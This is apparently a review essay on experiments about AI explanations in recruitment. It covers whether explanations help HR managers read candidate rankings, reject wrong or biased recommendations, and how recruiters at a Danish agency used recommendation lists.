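In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 participants predict whether university students would drop out, recording a first choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. This would be an important improvement on the hiring experiment because it separates people who changed their minds from people who had agreed with the AI all along. The explanation showed the importance of each item of information as highlighting, a bar chart or text, and some participants got no explanation.

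When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its suggestion 43% of the time. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect, although it conveyed the same kind of information. The estimates are very uncertain (2 to 22 times for the text), but they suggest that the form of an explanation can change a decision even when its content is much the same.

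In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed a normal attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers later thought they had hidden it too well. These participants weren't simply careless, since they did about as well on the task as people in a supervised lab. A better reason may be that the AI had agreed with all of them on that case. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

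If recruiters behave the same way, they will read an explanation closely mostly when the system recommends someone they wouldn't have picked. The 2024 hiring experiment gave participants little chance to do this, because they saw five possible matches in random order and were never told which one to choose.

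## Do HR managers understand the explanations they are shown?

A marketing image for the recruiting software CVViZ shows a ranked list of applicants. The top candidate has an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explains the ranking. A recruiter looking at the list couldn't tell whether there was a good reason for it, such as a modest salary demand, or the software had made a mistake.

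Yannick Kalff and Katharina Simbeck, of HTW Berlin, discuss this image and others from vendors' websites in *Explained, yet misunderstood*. Most of the dashboards that vendors advertised as AI did not indicate that AI had produced the results. Some showed unexplained figures for performance or the risk that an employee would leave. Kalff and Simbeck suspect that vendors often leave explanations out on purpose. Advertising may not match the finished product, though, and the images date from 2025 or earlier. Workday and Ashby now show which requirements each candidate meets.

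The two researchers rebuilt part of the CVViZ list with three invented candidates, and tested whether adding reasons would help people read it. They collected answers from 410 HR managers in Germany, a broader group than recruiters, in February 2025, according to the data release, HTW Berlin's *Standards for transparent AI in Human Resource Management (TRANKI)* (2025). Everyone first judged a plain list with only a rank, a name and a skill match. Each person then judged a second version with one extra column, which the researchers picked at random from three:

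| Candidate | "Important features" | "What if?" (counterfactuals) | "Ranking criteria" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M. Muster | Expected salary, work experience | Lower if expected salary is above €49,000 | The same for everyone: more than 5 years' experience, expected salary below €50,000, additional qualifications |
| 2. N. Tranh | Qualification, skills, training on the job | Higher if expected salary is below €53,000 | |
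| 3. O. Çelebi | Expected salary | First with 5 more years' experience | |

The "important features" column is a very reduced feature attribution that doesn't show how much each item counted or in which direction. Expected salary appears next to both the first and the last candidate, and the reader has to guess that it helped one and hurt the other.

### Ratings rose, but correct answers often fell

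The HR managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each version was, and whether they could act on it. Average ratings rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria. All three increases were statistically significant.

The increases in ratings are also about the same size as the differences between the groups' ratings of the plain list. The people who would later see important features gave the plain list 3.10, the same rating the counterfactual group gave its improved version. Because the plain list always came first, some of the increase may come from seeing a second version with something added to it. The experiment had no group that rated the plain list twice to show how much of it did.

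To measure understanding, Kalff and Simbeck gave participants five statements about the dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "you can't tell", so someone guessing blindly would get about 1.7 of the five right. The researchers also sorted participants into three levels of AI literacy, based on how they rated their own knowledge. The average number of correct answers changed as follows:

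| Self-rated AI literacy | Important features | Counterfactuals | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

(An asterisk marks a change with a p-value below 0.05.)

Even with the plain list, the HR managers answered only about half of the questions correctly. When the list included ranking criteria, they did worse at every level of literacy and scored not much better than guessing, although they rated this version higher than the plain one.

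The evidence against ranking criteria is stronger than the evidence against counterfactuals. With nine comparisons, one or two can easily look significant by chance. A strict correction would lower the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.006, and only two results would pass: the fall for medium-literacy users with ranking criteria and the rise for high-literacy users with important features. But the three falls with ranking criteria are all about half an answer, and three separate groups are unlikely to drop by such similar amounts by chance. The counterfactual results go in different directions, and the drop among low-literacy users (p = 0.031) could well be due to chance.

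The fixed order may also have lowered scores on the second set of statements, whatever the column contained, because people could have been tired or bored by then. This can't explain the differences between the columns, since all three groups had the same order. But it makes it hard to tell whether ranking criteria confused people or just failed to help while their attention faded.

### The one large gain

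The exception is the group with high self-rated literacy that saw important features. Its average rose from 1.98, the lowest score in the experiment, to 3.35, the highest. Kalff and Simbeck call the result "astonishing" and suspect that this group was unusual, because the other two high-literacy groups had scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain list.

A group that starts low by bad luck will tend to do better the second time without help. If the high-literacy group shown important features had started at the average of the other two high-literacy groups, about 2.4, it would have gained just under one answer instead of 1.4. So luck at the start might explain roughly a third of the rise. The rest is harder to dismiss, because this group also scored highest when only the second round is compared, with 3.35 against 2.55 for counterfactuals and 2.04 for ranking criteria.

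Kalff and Simbeck conclude that only people with a thorough knowledge of AI could use the important features column. It is odd that the benefit depended on AI knowledge, because reading "expected salary, work experience" requires none, yet the medium-literacy group gained almost nothing from the same words. Until someone repeats the experiment, it seems safer to say that the important features column probably did less harm than the other two and may have helped.

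The HR managers saw a few plain words and no plot, so this finding may not apply to the charts that data scientists use for the same purpose. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations under the GDPR, some participants found standard feature-attribution plots confusing, and two thought they could mislead.

### Why might a reason make a list harder to read?

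Kalff and Simbeck suggest that detailed ranking criteria overwhelmed people. This seems unlikely, because the criteria column contained only three short lines and had fewer words than the counterfactuals. People who screen CVs for a living read longer lists of requirements every day.

False inference seems a more likely cause. Suppose the ranking for the payroll vacancy in Rotterdam had the criterion "two years of payroll work" next to it. A manager could easily assume that Daan, in second place, has those two years, but the column shows only which criteria the model uses, not who meets them. In the experiment, a manager who made this kind of assumption would answer "yes" where the right answer was "you can't tell". Another of the five statements was "The data foundation is known". Someone who had just read a list of criteria might well agree, although criteria don't show what data the model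 used.

The paper gives only total scores, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. The data are public, and counting how often people switched from "you can't tell" to a definite answer would be a good test. It would also show whether the new columns changed the correct answer to any of the statements. If they did, the before-and-after comparison would be less meaningful.

The proposed cause for counterfactuals, the effort of reasoning about something that isn't the case, is more convincing. To use the note that Tranh would rank higher with an expected salary below €53,000, a reader has to work out that Tranh is asking for at least that much, that this lowers Tranh's rank, and that the note doesn't show how Tranh compares with Muster on everything else.

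Experiments outside hiring have had mixed results with counterfactuals. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, note that people consistently like counterfactuals, but only some studies find that they help people understand the model better. In their own experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved the estimates, but those that named a single alternative value didn't.

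However, ranges may not solve the HR managers' problem. When the participants later had to predict the AI's output for a new house, those who had seen ranges did no better than anyone else. Predicting the AI's output is closer to understanding a ranking than estimating a price is. Two of the three notes on the HR dashboard were also a kind of range, since they applied to any salary above or below a limit.

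The hiring experiment was part of HTW Berlin's project *Standards for Transparent AI (TranKI)*. The project's website recommends counterfactuals as one of the features that help users understand a system's output, along with displays of the influential variables and of uncertainty. However, the experiment gives little support for counterfactuals, at least in the form that the HR managers saw.

### People who said they understood AI did worse on the plain list

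Overconfidence is the third proposed cause. On the plain list, people with low self-rated literacy averaged about 2.8 correct answers across the three groups, and people with high self-rated literacy about 2.3. Kalff and Simbeck take this as a sign that people who rated their literacy as high overestimated themselves.

The literacy measure makes this plausible. It consisted of 15 statements from a questionnaire called SNAIL, all beginning with "I can", such as "I can explain how machine learning works at a general level". The HR managers didn't have to give any such explanation, so "high-literacy" in this experiment describes managers who claim to know a lot about AI.

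Self-ratings are a poor guide to knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test with right and wrong answers. The correlation between the two was 0.055, so self-ratings explained about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used a questionnaire other than SNAIL, so the exact figure may not carry over.

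*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) used SNAIL, a scale on which people rate their own AI literacy. In the first study, 246 people used AI to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. Those who rated their AI literacy higher were more confident about their answers but judged their own performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

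Overconfident people are not necessarily worse at a task. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tested whether people could recognise AI-generated videos, and those with higher self-rated literacy did better than others but still overestimated themselves. In contrast, the more confident HR managers did worse. Kalff and Simbeck did not ask the managers how many of the five statements they thought they had got right, which is the usual way to measure overconfidence.

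Some people may also have clicked through the survey, choosing high numbers on the questionnaire and answering the statements carelessly. They would appear highly literate but score close to chance. This could explain part of the gap on the plain list, but careless people wouldn't have reached 3.35 in the second round.

The self-ratings also weaken a claim about who appreciates explanations. Kalff and Simbeck report that ratings of the dashboard rose significantly only among people with medium or high literacy, and infer that users need some prior knowledge to benefit. But the low-literacy group had only 91 people, about 30 for each version, and its ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the other groups. In a group that small, a real gain of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

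### Does training help?

Kalff and Simbeck recommend training HR staff on the specific tools they use, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether training helps HR staff read a candidate ranking more accurately. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what European law requires. They point out that corporate courses mostly teach people to be productive with AI, and much less to notice when it fails.

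Two experiments address the question somewhat more directly, and both suggest that what people learn matters more than how much they learn. In *Check the box!* (2023), people screened applicants with an AI dashboard. Those who had been warned about possible errors in the system checked its output more thoroughly, while those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved the way students used a language model in a science task. It barely changed how they rated their own skills, and those ratings didn't predict how well they did, so an employer who evaluated such a workshop with a feedback form would probably miss its effect.

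Training can also make some people worse at using AI advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial that showed people where their own answers had gone wrong and why. The tutorial improved the use of AI advice among people who had overestimated themselves but worsened it among people who had underestimated themselves, with no overall gain. If HR managers are similar, a course meant to make them more careful could help the overconfident ones but unsettle those who were already reading the list correctly.

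Studies that measured people's existing AI literacy or experience, without training them, have had mixed results. In a pilot by Heimbach, Ruthsatz and Mueller (2025), *The Effects of Judge's AI Literacy and Bias Blind Spot*, people playing HR managers decided on promotions, and those with higher AI literacy relied less on a biased algorithm. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that previous experience with AI or hiring made no difference to how far 528 people followed biased recommendations. Experience isn't the same as literacy, but this result is evidence against the idea that HR staff will learn to interpret these systems just by using them.

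The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires European employers to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but not to guarantee any individual's level. An employer could therefore comply by running a course that leaves staff as likely to misread a ranking as before. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the stricter duty to have competent, trained people oversee hiring software still stands. An employer who picks those people by asking who feels confident with AI may choose the ones who did worst on the plain list. Five factual questions about the company's own dashboard would be a better guide and take a few minutes.

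## Do explanations help people reject wrong or biased recommendations?

In experiments so far, explanations mostly haven't helped people reject wrong or biased recommendations. Researchers call following a wrong recommendation "overreliance". In the most direct test in hiring, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) gave students and HR employees advice on job candidates, some of it deliberately wrong, to see whether explanations helped them notice the errors. Wrong advice harmed their decisions about as much with an explanation as without one.

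Studies of biased recommendations are also discouraging, but they are less direct evidence because most tested members of the public rather than hiring professionals, and several included no explanations with the recommendations.

### Sixteen CVs with known answers

Cecil and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,403 people in total. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company, and judged 16 two-page CVs, one at a time, as suitable or unsuitable. The researchers wrote the CVs so that exactly half of the candidates met the selection criteria, which gave each CV a correct answer. This makes accuracy much easier to interpret than in Schellingerhout and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

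Some participants worked alone. The others saw the verdicts of a supposed prescreening, which were correct for 12 of the 16 CVs (75%). The researchers chose at random which CVs got a wrong verdict, so the errors didn't depend on how hard a CV was to judge.

Two of the experiments compared advice from a colleague with advice from an AI, and neither included explanations. The other three compared AI advice with and without an explanation, and found these levels of accuracy:

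| Explanation | Participants | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 328 students | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 143 students | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| A bar for each criterion | 320 students | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

(The last two columns include everyone who got advice, with or without an explanation.)

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and correct advice raised it by 4 to 8. People agreed with wrong advice about 38% of the time, but people without advice also got about 28% of the CVs wrong. The advice itself therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 38 points, and many of those who agreed with it would probably have made the same mistake alone.

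Overall accuracy in the three experiments was 74.4%, 73.6% and 74.3% with explanations, compared with 73.7%, 72.8% and 72.6% for people who got the same advice without them. A participant who followed all the advice would have scored 75%, slightly more than any of these groups.

In the 60-second experiment, people who got advice with heatmaps did significantly better than people who got no advice. Most of that gain came from the advice itself, since people who got it without heatmaps did almost as well.

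Explanations could still have helped on the CVs with wrong verdicts, which these overall scores don't separate out. On those CVs, the odds of a right answer were 1.26 times as high with the heatmap as without it under the time limit, 0.75 times as high with no time limit, and 1.07 times as high with the bars. None of these effects was statistically significant. Pooling them gives an odds ratio of roughly 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.3, which corresponds to a change in accuracy between 3 points worse and 6 points better. Explanations may therefore have helped a little, but they would have had to add about 10 points to cancel the harm of wrong advice.

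The heatmaps may have been a poor way to help people reject wrong advice. They coloured the words that most influenced the AI, using darker colours for more influential words, and some participants found them overwhelming. Without the time limit, people followed correct advice more often when they had a heatmap, but they didn't reject wrong advice more often.

Even a clear heatmap shows only where the AI found its evidence. If the software wrongly rejected Noor for the payroll job, the heatmap might shade "HR assistant" and "monthly payroll" darkly, but the recruiter would still have to work out whether she met the requirement.

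### The bars should have exposed the errors

The criterion bars avoided this difficulty. Each bar showed how far the candidate met one criterion, from 0% to 100%, and was green at 100% and red below that. According to the instructions, a candidate was suitable only if they fully met the criteria.

This meant the explanation could contradict the verdict. Cecil and colleagues give the example of a candidate with only green bars whom the AI still calls unsuitable. Anyone can see that something is wrong by comparing the colours with the verdict, without knowing about AI or quality management. People got 74% of the 16 CVs right, but if the bars were accurate for every CV, as this example implies, they could have got them all right by looking only for red bars.

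Fok and Weld argued that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The bars seem to have let people do that, at least if they trusted the bars, but still didn't help much. So people may need a way to check, but they also have to use it.

Cecil and colleagues suggest that the verdict acted as an anchor, drawing people's attention to whatever agreed with it. Someone who reads "unsuitable" before opening the CV will look for weaknesses, and most CVs have at least one. Alternatively, participants may have distrusted the bars as much as the verdict, since both came from the same software, or may never have thought to compare the two. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

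The bars did change how people felt. Participants rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7, and people with no advice averaged 5.18. The published estimates for the others are:

| | Wrong advice | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.97 | 5.40 |
| Verdict and bars | 5.31 | 5.36 |

People who saw only the verdict were less sure of themselves when it was wrong, so they had some sense of the error. People who also saw the bars were almost as sure of themselves when the verdict was wrong as when it was right.

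Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars made wrong advice easier to spot and so made people more confident in overruling it. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, because people who saw the bars overruled wrong advice barely more often than those who didn't. It seems at least as likely that the bars reassured some of the people who followed it. A good test would compare the confidence of people who followed wrong advice with that of people who rejected it, separately with and without bars. If the bars did give false reassurance, that would be harmful at work, because a vague doubt often makes a recruiter read a CV again.

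### HR employees were just as vulnerable, but saw no explanations

All the participants in the three explanation experiments were students, although between a quarter and a half had some HR experience. HR employees took part in only one of the earlier experiments. The 242 employees had an average of three years in the field, and just over half worked in recruitment. They had 45 seconds per CV and were given a verdict from either a colleague or an AI, without an explanation.

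Their accuracy was 68.2% without advice, 71.4% with correct advice and 55.9% with incorrect advice. Students doing the same task scored 68.2%, 72.7% and 57.6%. Because the two groups performed similarly, Cecil and colleagues used students for the remaining experiments.

That is good evidence that HR staff also follow wrong advice, but much weaker evidence about how they would use an explanation. Recruiters read lists of requirements all day, and these five experiments can't show whether they would immediately spot a row of green bars next to a rejection or be so used to such displays that they stop looking at them.

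*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) compared how an algorithm and a human expert influenced working recruiters screening CVs. The recruiters reported more trust in the human expert, yet they relied on the algorithm even when its recommendations were inconsistent. Recruiters who say they are sceptical of AI may therefore still follow its recommendations.

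Recruiters could be better or worse at rejecting wrong recommendations than the participants in Cecil and colleagues' study. The participants knew that a mistake would hurt nobody, so they may have made less effort than a recruiter whose client will complain. But they also had a fixed list of criteria with no exceptions. A recruiter who is free to decide that Noor's bakery experience is "close enough" can more easily persuade themselves to agree with the software.

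### Following a biased recommendation can cost nothing

Wrong verdicts in Cecil and colleagues' task conflicted with the CV, but a biased recommendation can be consistent with the CVs because every candidate it favours may be qualified. Wilson and colleagues designed their study to create this situation. Their 528 participants were members of the public living in the United States, many of whom reported a little experience of hiring or managing people. They completed 1,526 usable rounds of CV screening across 16 occupations.

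In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two of the candidates were white men and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. Earlier raters had judged these four CVs to be about equally good. The fifth candidate was an unqualified decoy. Names and memberships of student or ethnic associations signalled each man's race or ethnicity.

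The AI recommendations were simulated. In the moderate version, they favoured one group about as often as real language models had in the researchers' own tests, or reversed that preference. In the severe version, they always favoured both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, participants chose as follows:

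| AI recommendations | Shortlists with more white than non-white men |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favour white men | 75% |
| Always favour white men | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-white men | 25% |
| Always favour non-white men | 9% |

Participants showed no preference without biased advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched the AI's almost exactly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs.

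The gap between candidates' chances was smaller than the 90% figure suggests. People had to choose three of the four qualified men, so every shortlist without the decoy contained two from one group and one from the other. Under the most biased recommendations, a white candidate for a high-status job made the shortlist about 95% of the time and an equally qualified non-white candidate about 55%. That gap is large and unjust, but the recommendations didn't completely exclude either group.

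Participants also had little reason to resist the AI's suggestion. They had four equally good CVs for three places, so following it broke the tie without making any single shortlist worse. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would accept a clearly weaker candidate because of a biased recommendation. Still, near-ties are common in practice. Nair and colleagues found that most candidates in their real lists were practically indistinguishable, and a small bias could decide the order of such candidates.

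A low opinion of the AI protected people from its bias only in some cases. Among people who thought the recommendations were poor, the chance of a mostly white shortlist for a high-status job still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI always favoured non-white men. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 points on average when severe bias followed common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people recognise familiar forms of bias more easily. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings are tentative.

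One possible remedy is an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that many employers use in bias training. Participants who took the test before the screening chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

"Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people either biased or unbiased recommendations about applicants, and about 60% failed to notice the bias. Those who noticed it relied on the recommendations less, according to Wilson and colleagues' account of the experiment.

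Neither experiment was designed to test explanations, but an ordinary summary of qualifications probably wouldn't have made the bias obvious. In Wilson and colleagues' task, a summary could have accurately listed each recommended man's strengths and left out that the men the AI didn't recommend were just as good. The tests of language models' stated reasons also showed that race can influence a model without appearing in those reasons.

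### What happens when the explanation does reveal bias?

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested this question with 600 members of the public. Each participant read 14 short online biographies and decided, with an AI's suggestion, whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Software that looks for candidates online has to make similar guesses, and if it mistakes a professor for a teacher, that person may never hear about a suitable job.

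The AI was wrong about six of the 14 people, always in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group of participants saw only the AI's suggestions. Another group also saw highlighted words related to the work, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The third group instead saw highlighted words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering".

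In both cases, the highlighting accurately showed which words the model used. The researchers trained one simple model on each set of words and picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so all participants got the same suggestions, including the same mistakes, and only the reasons shown differed.

Highlighting words didn't make people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without highlighting, 56.9% with work-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences were not statistically significant. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have been right 57% of the time.

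Participants who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for those who saw work-related words. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But they were no better at choosing which suggestions to override. When the AI called a woman a teacher, they were more likely to change it to professor, whether or not that was correct.

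This indiscriminate suspicion still spread the errors more evenly between women and men. Without highlighting, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to about 10 points, partly because people mistook more of the men for teachers. Highlighting work-related words widened the gap.

The gap shrank because the AI's mistakes followed the stereotype and people resisted it. An employer stuck with a biased model might reasonably welcome that, but the improvement depends on the direction of the bias. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, language models favoured Black and female candidates. If a recruiter saw that such a model was using gender and assumed it favoured men, their corrections could widen the gap.

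For hiring, an explanation that lists only work-related words is the more worrying kind, because it can describe the model accurately without showing that its recommendations are fair. The hiring managers in the 2023 interviews wanted a chart to confirm that the model had ignored irrelevant details. In this experiment, a model that used only work-related words made exactly the same stereotyped mistakes, and people who saw those words considered it fairer and corrected fewer of its mistakes about men.

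The experiment was more extreme than ordinary use. Each participant saw only one type of highlighted word, whereas a real explanation might mix the two, and a 43% error rate is high for a commercial tool. Guessing an occupation is also a small part of recruitment. But because the task had correct answers, the experiment could distinguish good overrides from bad ones, unlike Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

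### Does a fairer ranking produce a fairer shortlist?

An employer could correct a biased ranking before anyone sees it, instead of relying on people to spot the bias. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a correction carries through to the candidates people choose. They recruited 142 participants in Europe through a crowdsourcing site to shortlist candidates for ten jobs, choosing one or three people from lists of 10 or 20. They separately interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience.

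The candidates had either European or non-European names, and the researchers gave the two groups equivalent qualifications. They then ordered the lists in three ways: by fitness for the job, with European candidates mostly near the top, or with non-European candidates mostly near the top. To measure the outcome, they compared each group's chance of making the shortlist:

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{P_{\text{European}} - P_{\text{non-European}}}{\text{the larger of the two}}$$

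A disparity of 0.41 means that a non-European candidate's chance was 41% lower. The results depended on how strongly people favoured the top of the list:

| Ordering | All tasks | Tasks where people mostly chose from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Europeans | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| By fitness | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Favours non-Europeans | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Moving European candidates up the list gave them a big advantage, but moving non-European candidates up by the same amount only brought them level with Europeans. Where people looked further down the list, the order hardly mattered. The disparity was 0.04 when the order favoured Europeans and 0.00 when it favoured non-Europeans.

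Participants in this experiment did override the ranking, but selectively and to the disadvantage of non-European candidates. Fabris and colleagues think that participants paid less attention to unfamiliar-looking profiles, even near the top, and kept scrolling until they found one that felt right. Regulators want people to be able to overrule the software, but this also lets them undo a correction that made the list fairer.

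Prejudice may not explain all of the imbalance. A non-European name alone seemed to make no difference. Non-European candidates who had studied and worked in Europe were shortlisted 18% of the time, compared with 17% for Europeans. Recent migrants, whose CVs listed foreign employers and universities, were shortlisted 12% of the time. Their CVs also used less common terms for the same jobs and degrees. Raters who couldn't see names, employers or universities had already scored these CVs slightly lower, at 3.04 out of 5 against 3.28 for the long-term residents, so some participants may have been reacting to the unfamiliar wording.

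Telling participants that an AI had selected the list made no detectable difference to their choices. They chose from the bottom half 24% of the time when they knew about the AI and 25% when they didn't. The similarity of the candidates mattered much more. Participants chose from the bottom half 31% of the time when the candidates were about equally suitable and 18% when some were clearly stronger. When some candidates are clearly stronger, choosing from the top is sensible if the ranking is good.

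The lists came without explanations, and most of the 12 recruiters interviewed assumed that the software had sorted candidates by years of experience or by the number of matching skills. It had actually used an overall fitness rating that combined education, experience and skills. A recruiter who wants someone experienced and believes that the list runs from most to least experienced may stop reading too early. A one-line explanation could correct that mistake, although the German HR managers who saw general ranking criteria next to a list understood the list no better, and often worse.

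People can also reject a recommendation that would have helped a minority candidate. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* reports an experiment in which participants were less likely to choose candidates of another race when an AI recommended them. Participants who saw no recommendations often chose such candidates. The researchers suspect a general aversion to advice from algorithms. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, observed people following recommendations almost perfectly. Because people don't always respond to recommendations in the same way, a test of one hiring tool may be a poor guide to another.

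### When have explanations reduced overreliance?

The best-known positive result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, which is most likely when the task is hard and the explanation is simple.

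This account fits some of the hiring results. A heatmap saves little effort, because the recruiter still has to read the coloured words and judge what they mean. Highlighted words in a biography don't show whether someone is a professor either. The account fits the criterion bars less well. Comparing a row of colours with a verdict takes a second or two, far less than reading two pages, so it should have been worth the effort. Perhaps participants didn't realise they could take this shortcut. A path that runs through a wall in a maze is obviously wrong, but someone looking at the bars first has to see why a mismatch matters.

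Contradictions did help in another experiment, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). Inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically, which is the effect Cecil and colleagues had hoped for. The results may differ because people come across an inconsistency within an explanation just by reading it, whereas in Cecil and colleagues' study they had to compare the bars with a separate verdict. No one seems to have tested this idea on candidate rankings.

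Mishra and colleagues' own experiment suggests that people respond more to agreement between an AI's conclusions than to conflict between them. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a car's photos with its specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. These participants followed the AI more when the two conclusions agreed, but seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed, so ignoring a conflict did no harm, but agreement was no reason to trust the AI more.

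Recruiters could easily make the same mistake with a product that rates skills, experience and education separately. The same software may have produced all three of Daan's high ratings from the same CV, and perhaps from the same payroll diploma, but they look like three independent points in his favour.

In the car experiment, written explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This lowers accuracy wherever the AI does worse than the person, and an employer who tests a hiring tool only by its average results would miss it. The average gain may not be typical either. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't improve it further.

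Other kinds of information have made people more careful. *Check the box!* tested warnings about errors, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* tested source passages. Neither kind of information explains how the AI reached its answer, but warnings give people a reason to check it and source passages help them do so.

The closest equivalent for a candidate ranking is a claim linked to a line in the CV, as in Workday's "Fit & Gap" view. Researchers could fairly easily test these links with real recruiters by planting errors, as in Cecil and colleagues' task. Even if the links worked, they would expose only factual mistakes. The shortlists in Wilson and colleagues' study would still have been biased if every claim about the four qualified men had matched their CVs.

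## When do working recruiters skip a ranking or accept it unchecked?

Recruiters tend to skip a ranking when they think they can find better people themselves. They tend to accept one unchecked when there are too many candidates to review, or when nobody is likely to blame them for a mistake. The evidence comes from one agency's logs, three sets of interviews and an experiment with 181 recruiters. Almost none of it involves rankings with explanations, so it is better evidence about how recruiters treat AI recommendations than about how they treat explanations.

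### Jobindex recruiters skipped more than a third of the lists

The largest record of recruiters' actual behaviour, as opposed to self-reports, comes from the Danish agency Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that its recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. On 21,695 jobs, or 37%, the recruiter skipped the recommended candidates. The other 63% counted as using the recommendations even if the recruiter looked at only part of the list, so recruiters may have studied them carefully on far fewer jobs.

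The recruiters apparently saw no reasons for the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers list what the screen showed about each candidate, such as current role, education, work experience and skills, but mention no explanation of the model's picks. The logs therefore show how often recruiters skipped a ranking, but not whether they would also have ignored its reasons, as many participants in the 2024 experiment ignored the weights, or whether good reasons would have persuaded them to skip fewer lists.

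Recruiters decided job by job whether to look at the ranking, often according to how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. Kaya and Bogers don't report whether recruiters skipped the ranking for hard jobs or easy ones. Either would make sense, because a recruiter may already know which keywords to type for a routine payroll vacancy, and may expect the model to recommend the wrong people for a rare specialism.

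### Did looking at the list make the shortlists fairer?

Kaya and Bogers measured how these choices affected women by dividing the share of women selected by the share of men selected, counting everyone whose CV was online at the time. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.8 means that a woman's chance of being selected was 80% of a man's.

| Who was selected | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The model's top candidates, all jobs | 0.70 |
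| People contacted on jobs where the recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted on jobs where the recruiter looked at the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, picked from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

(The "top candidates" are as many people from the top of the model's list as the recruiter ended up contacting for that job.)

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are "more than the sum of its parts", but their numbers only weakly support this. The difference between looking at the ranking and skipping it is small. The paper gives it as 0.063, but the averages it reports differ by only 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches a different comparison, between people found by searching after looking at the ranking and people found by recruiters who never looked at it.

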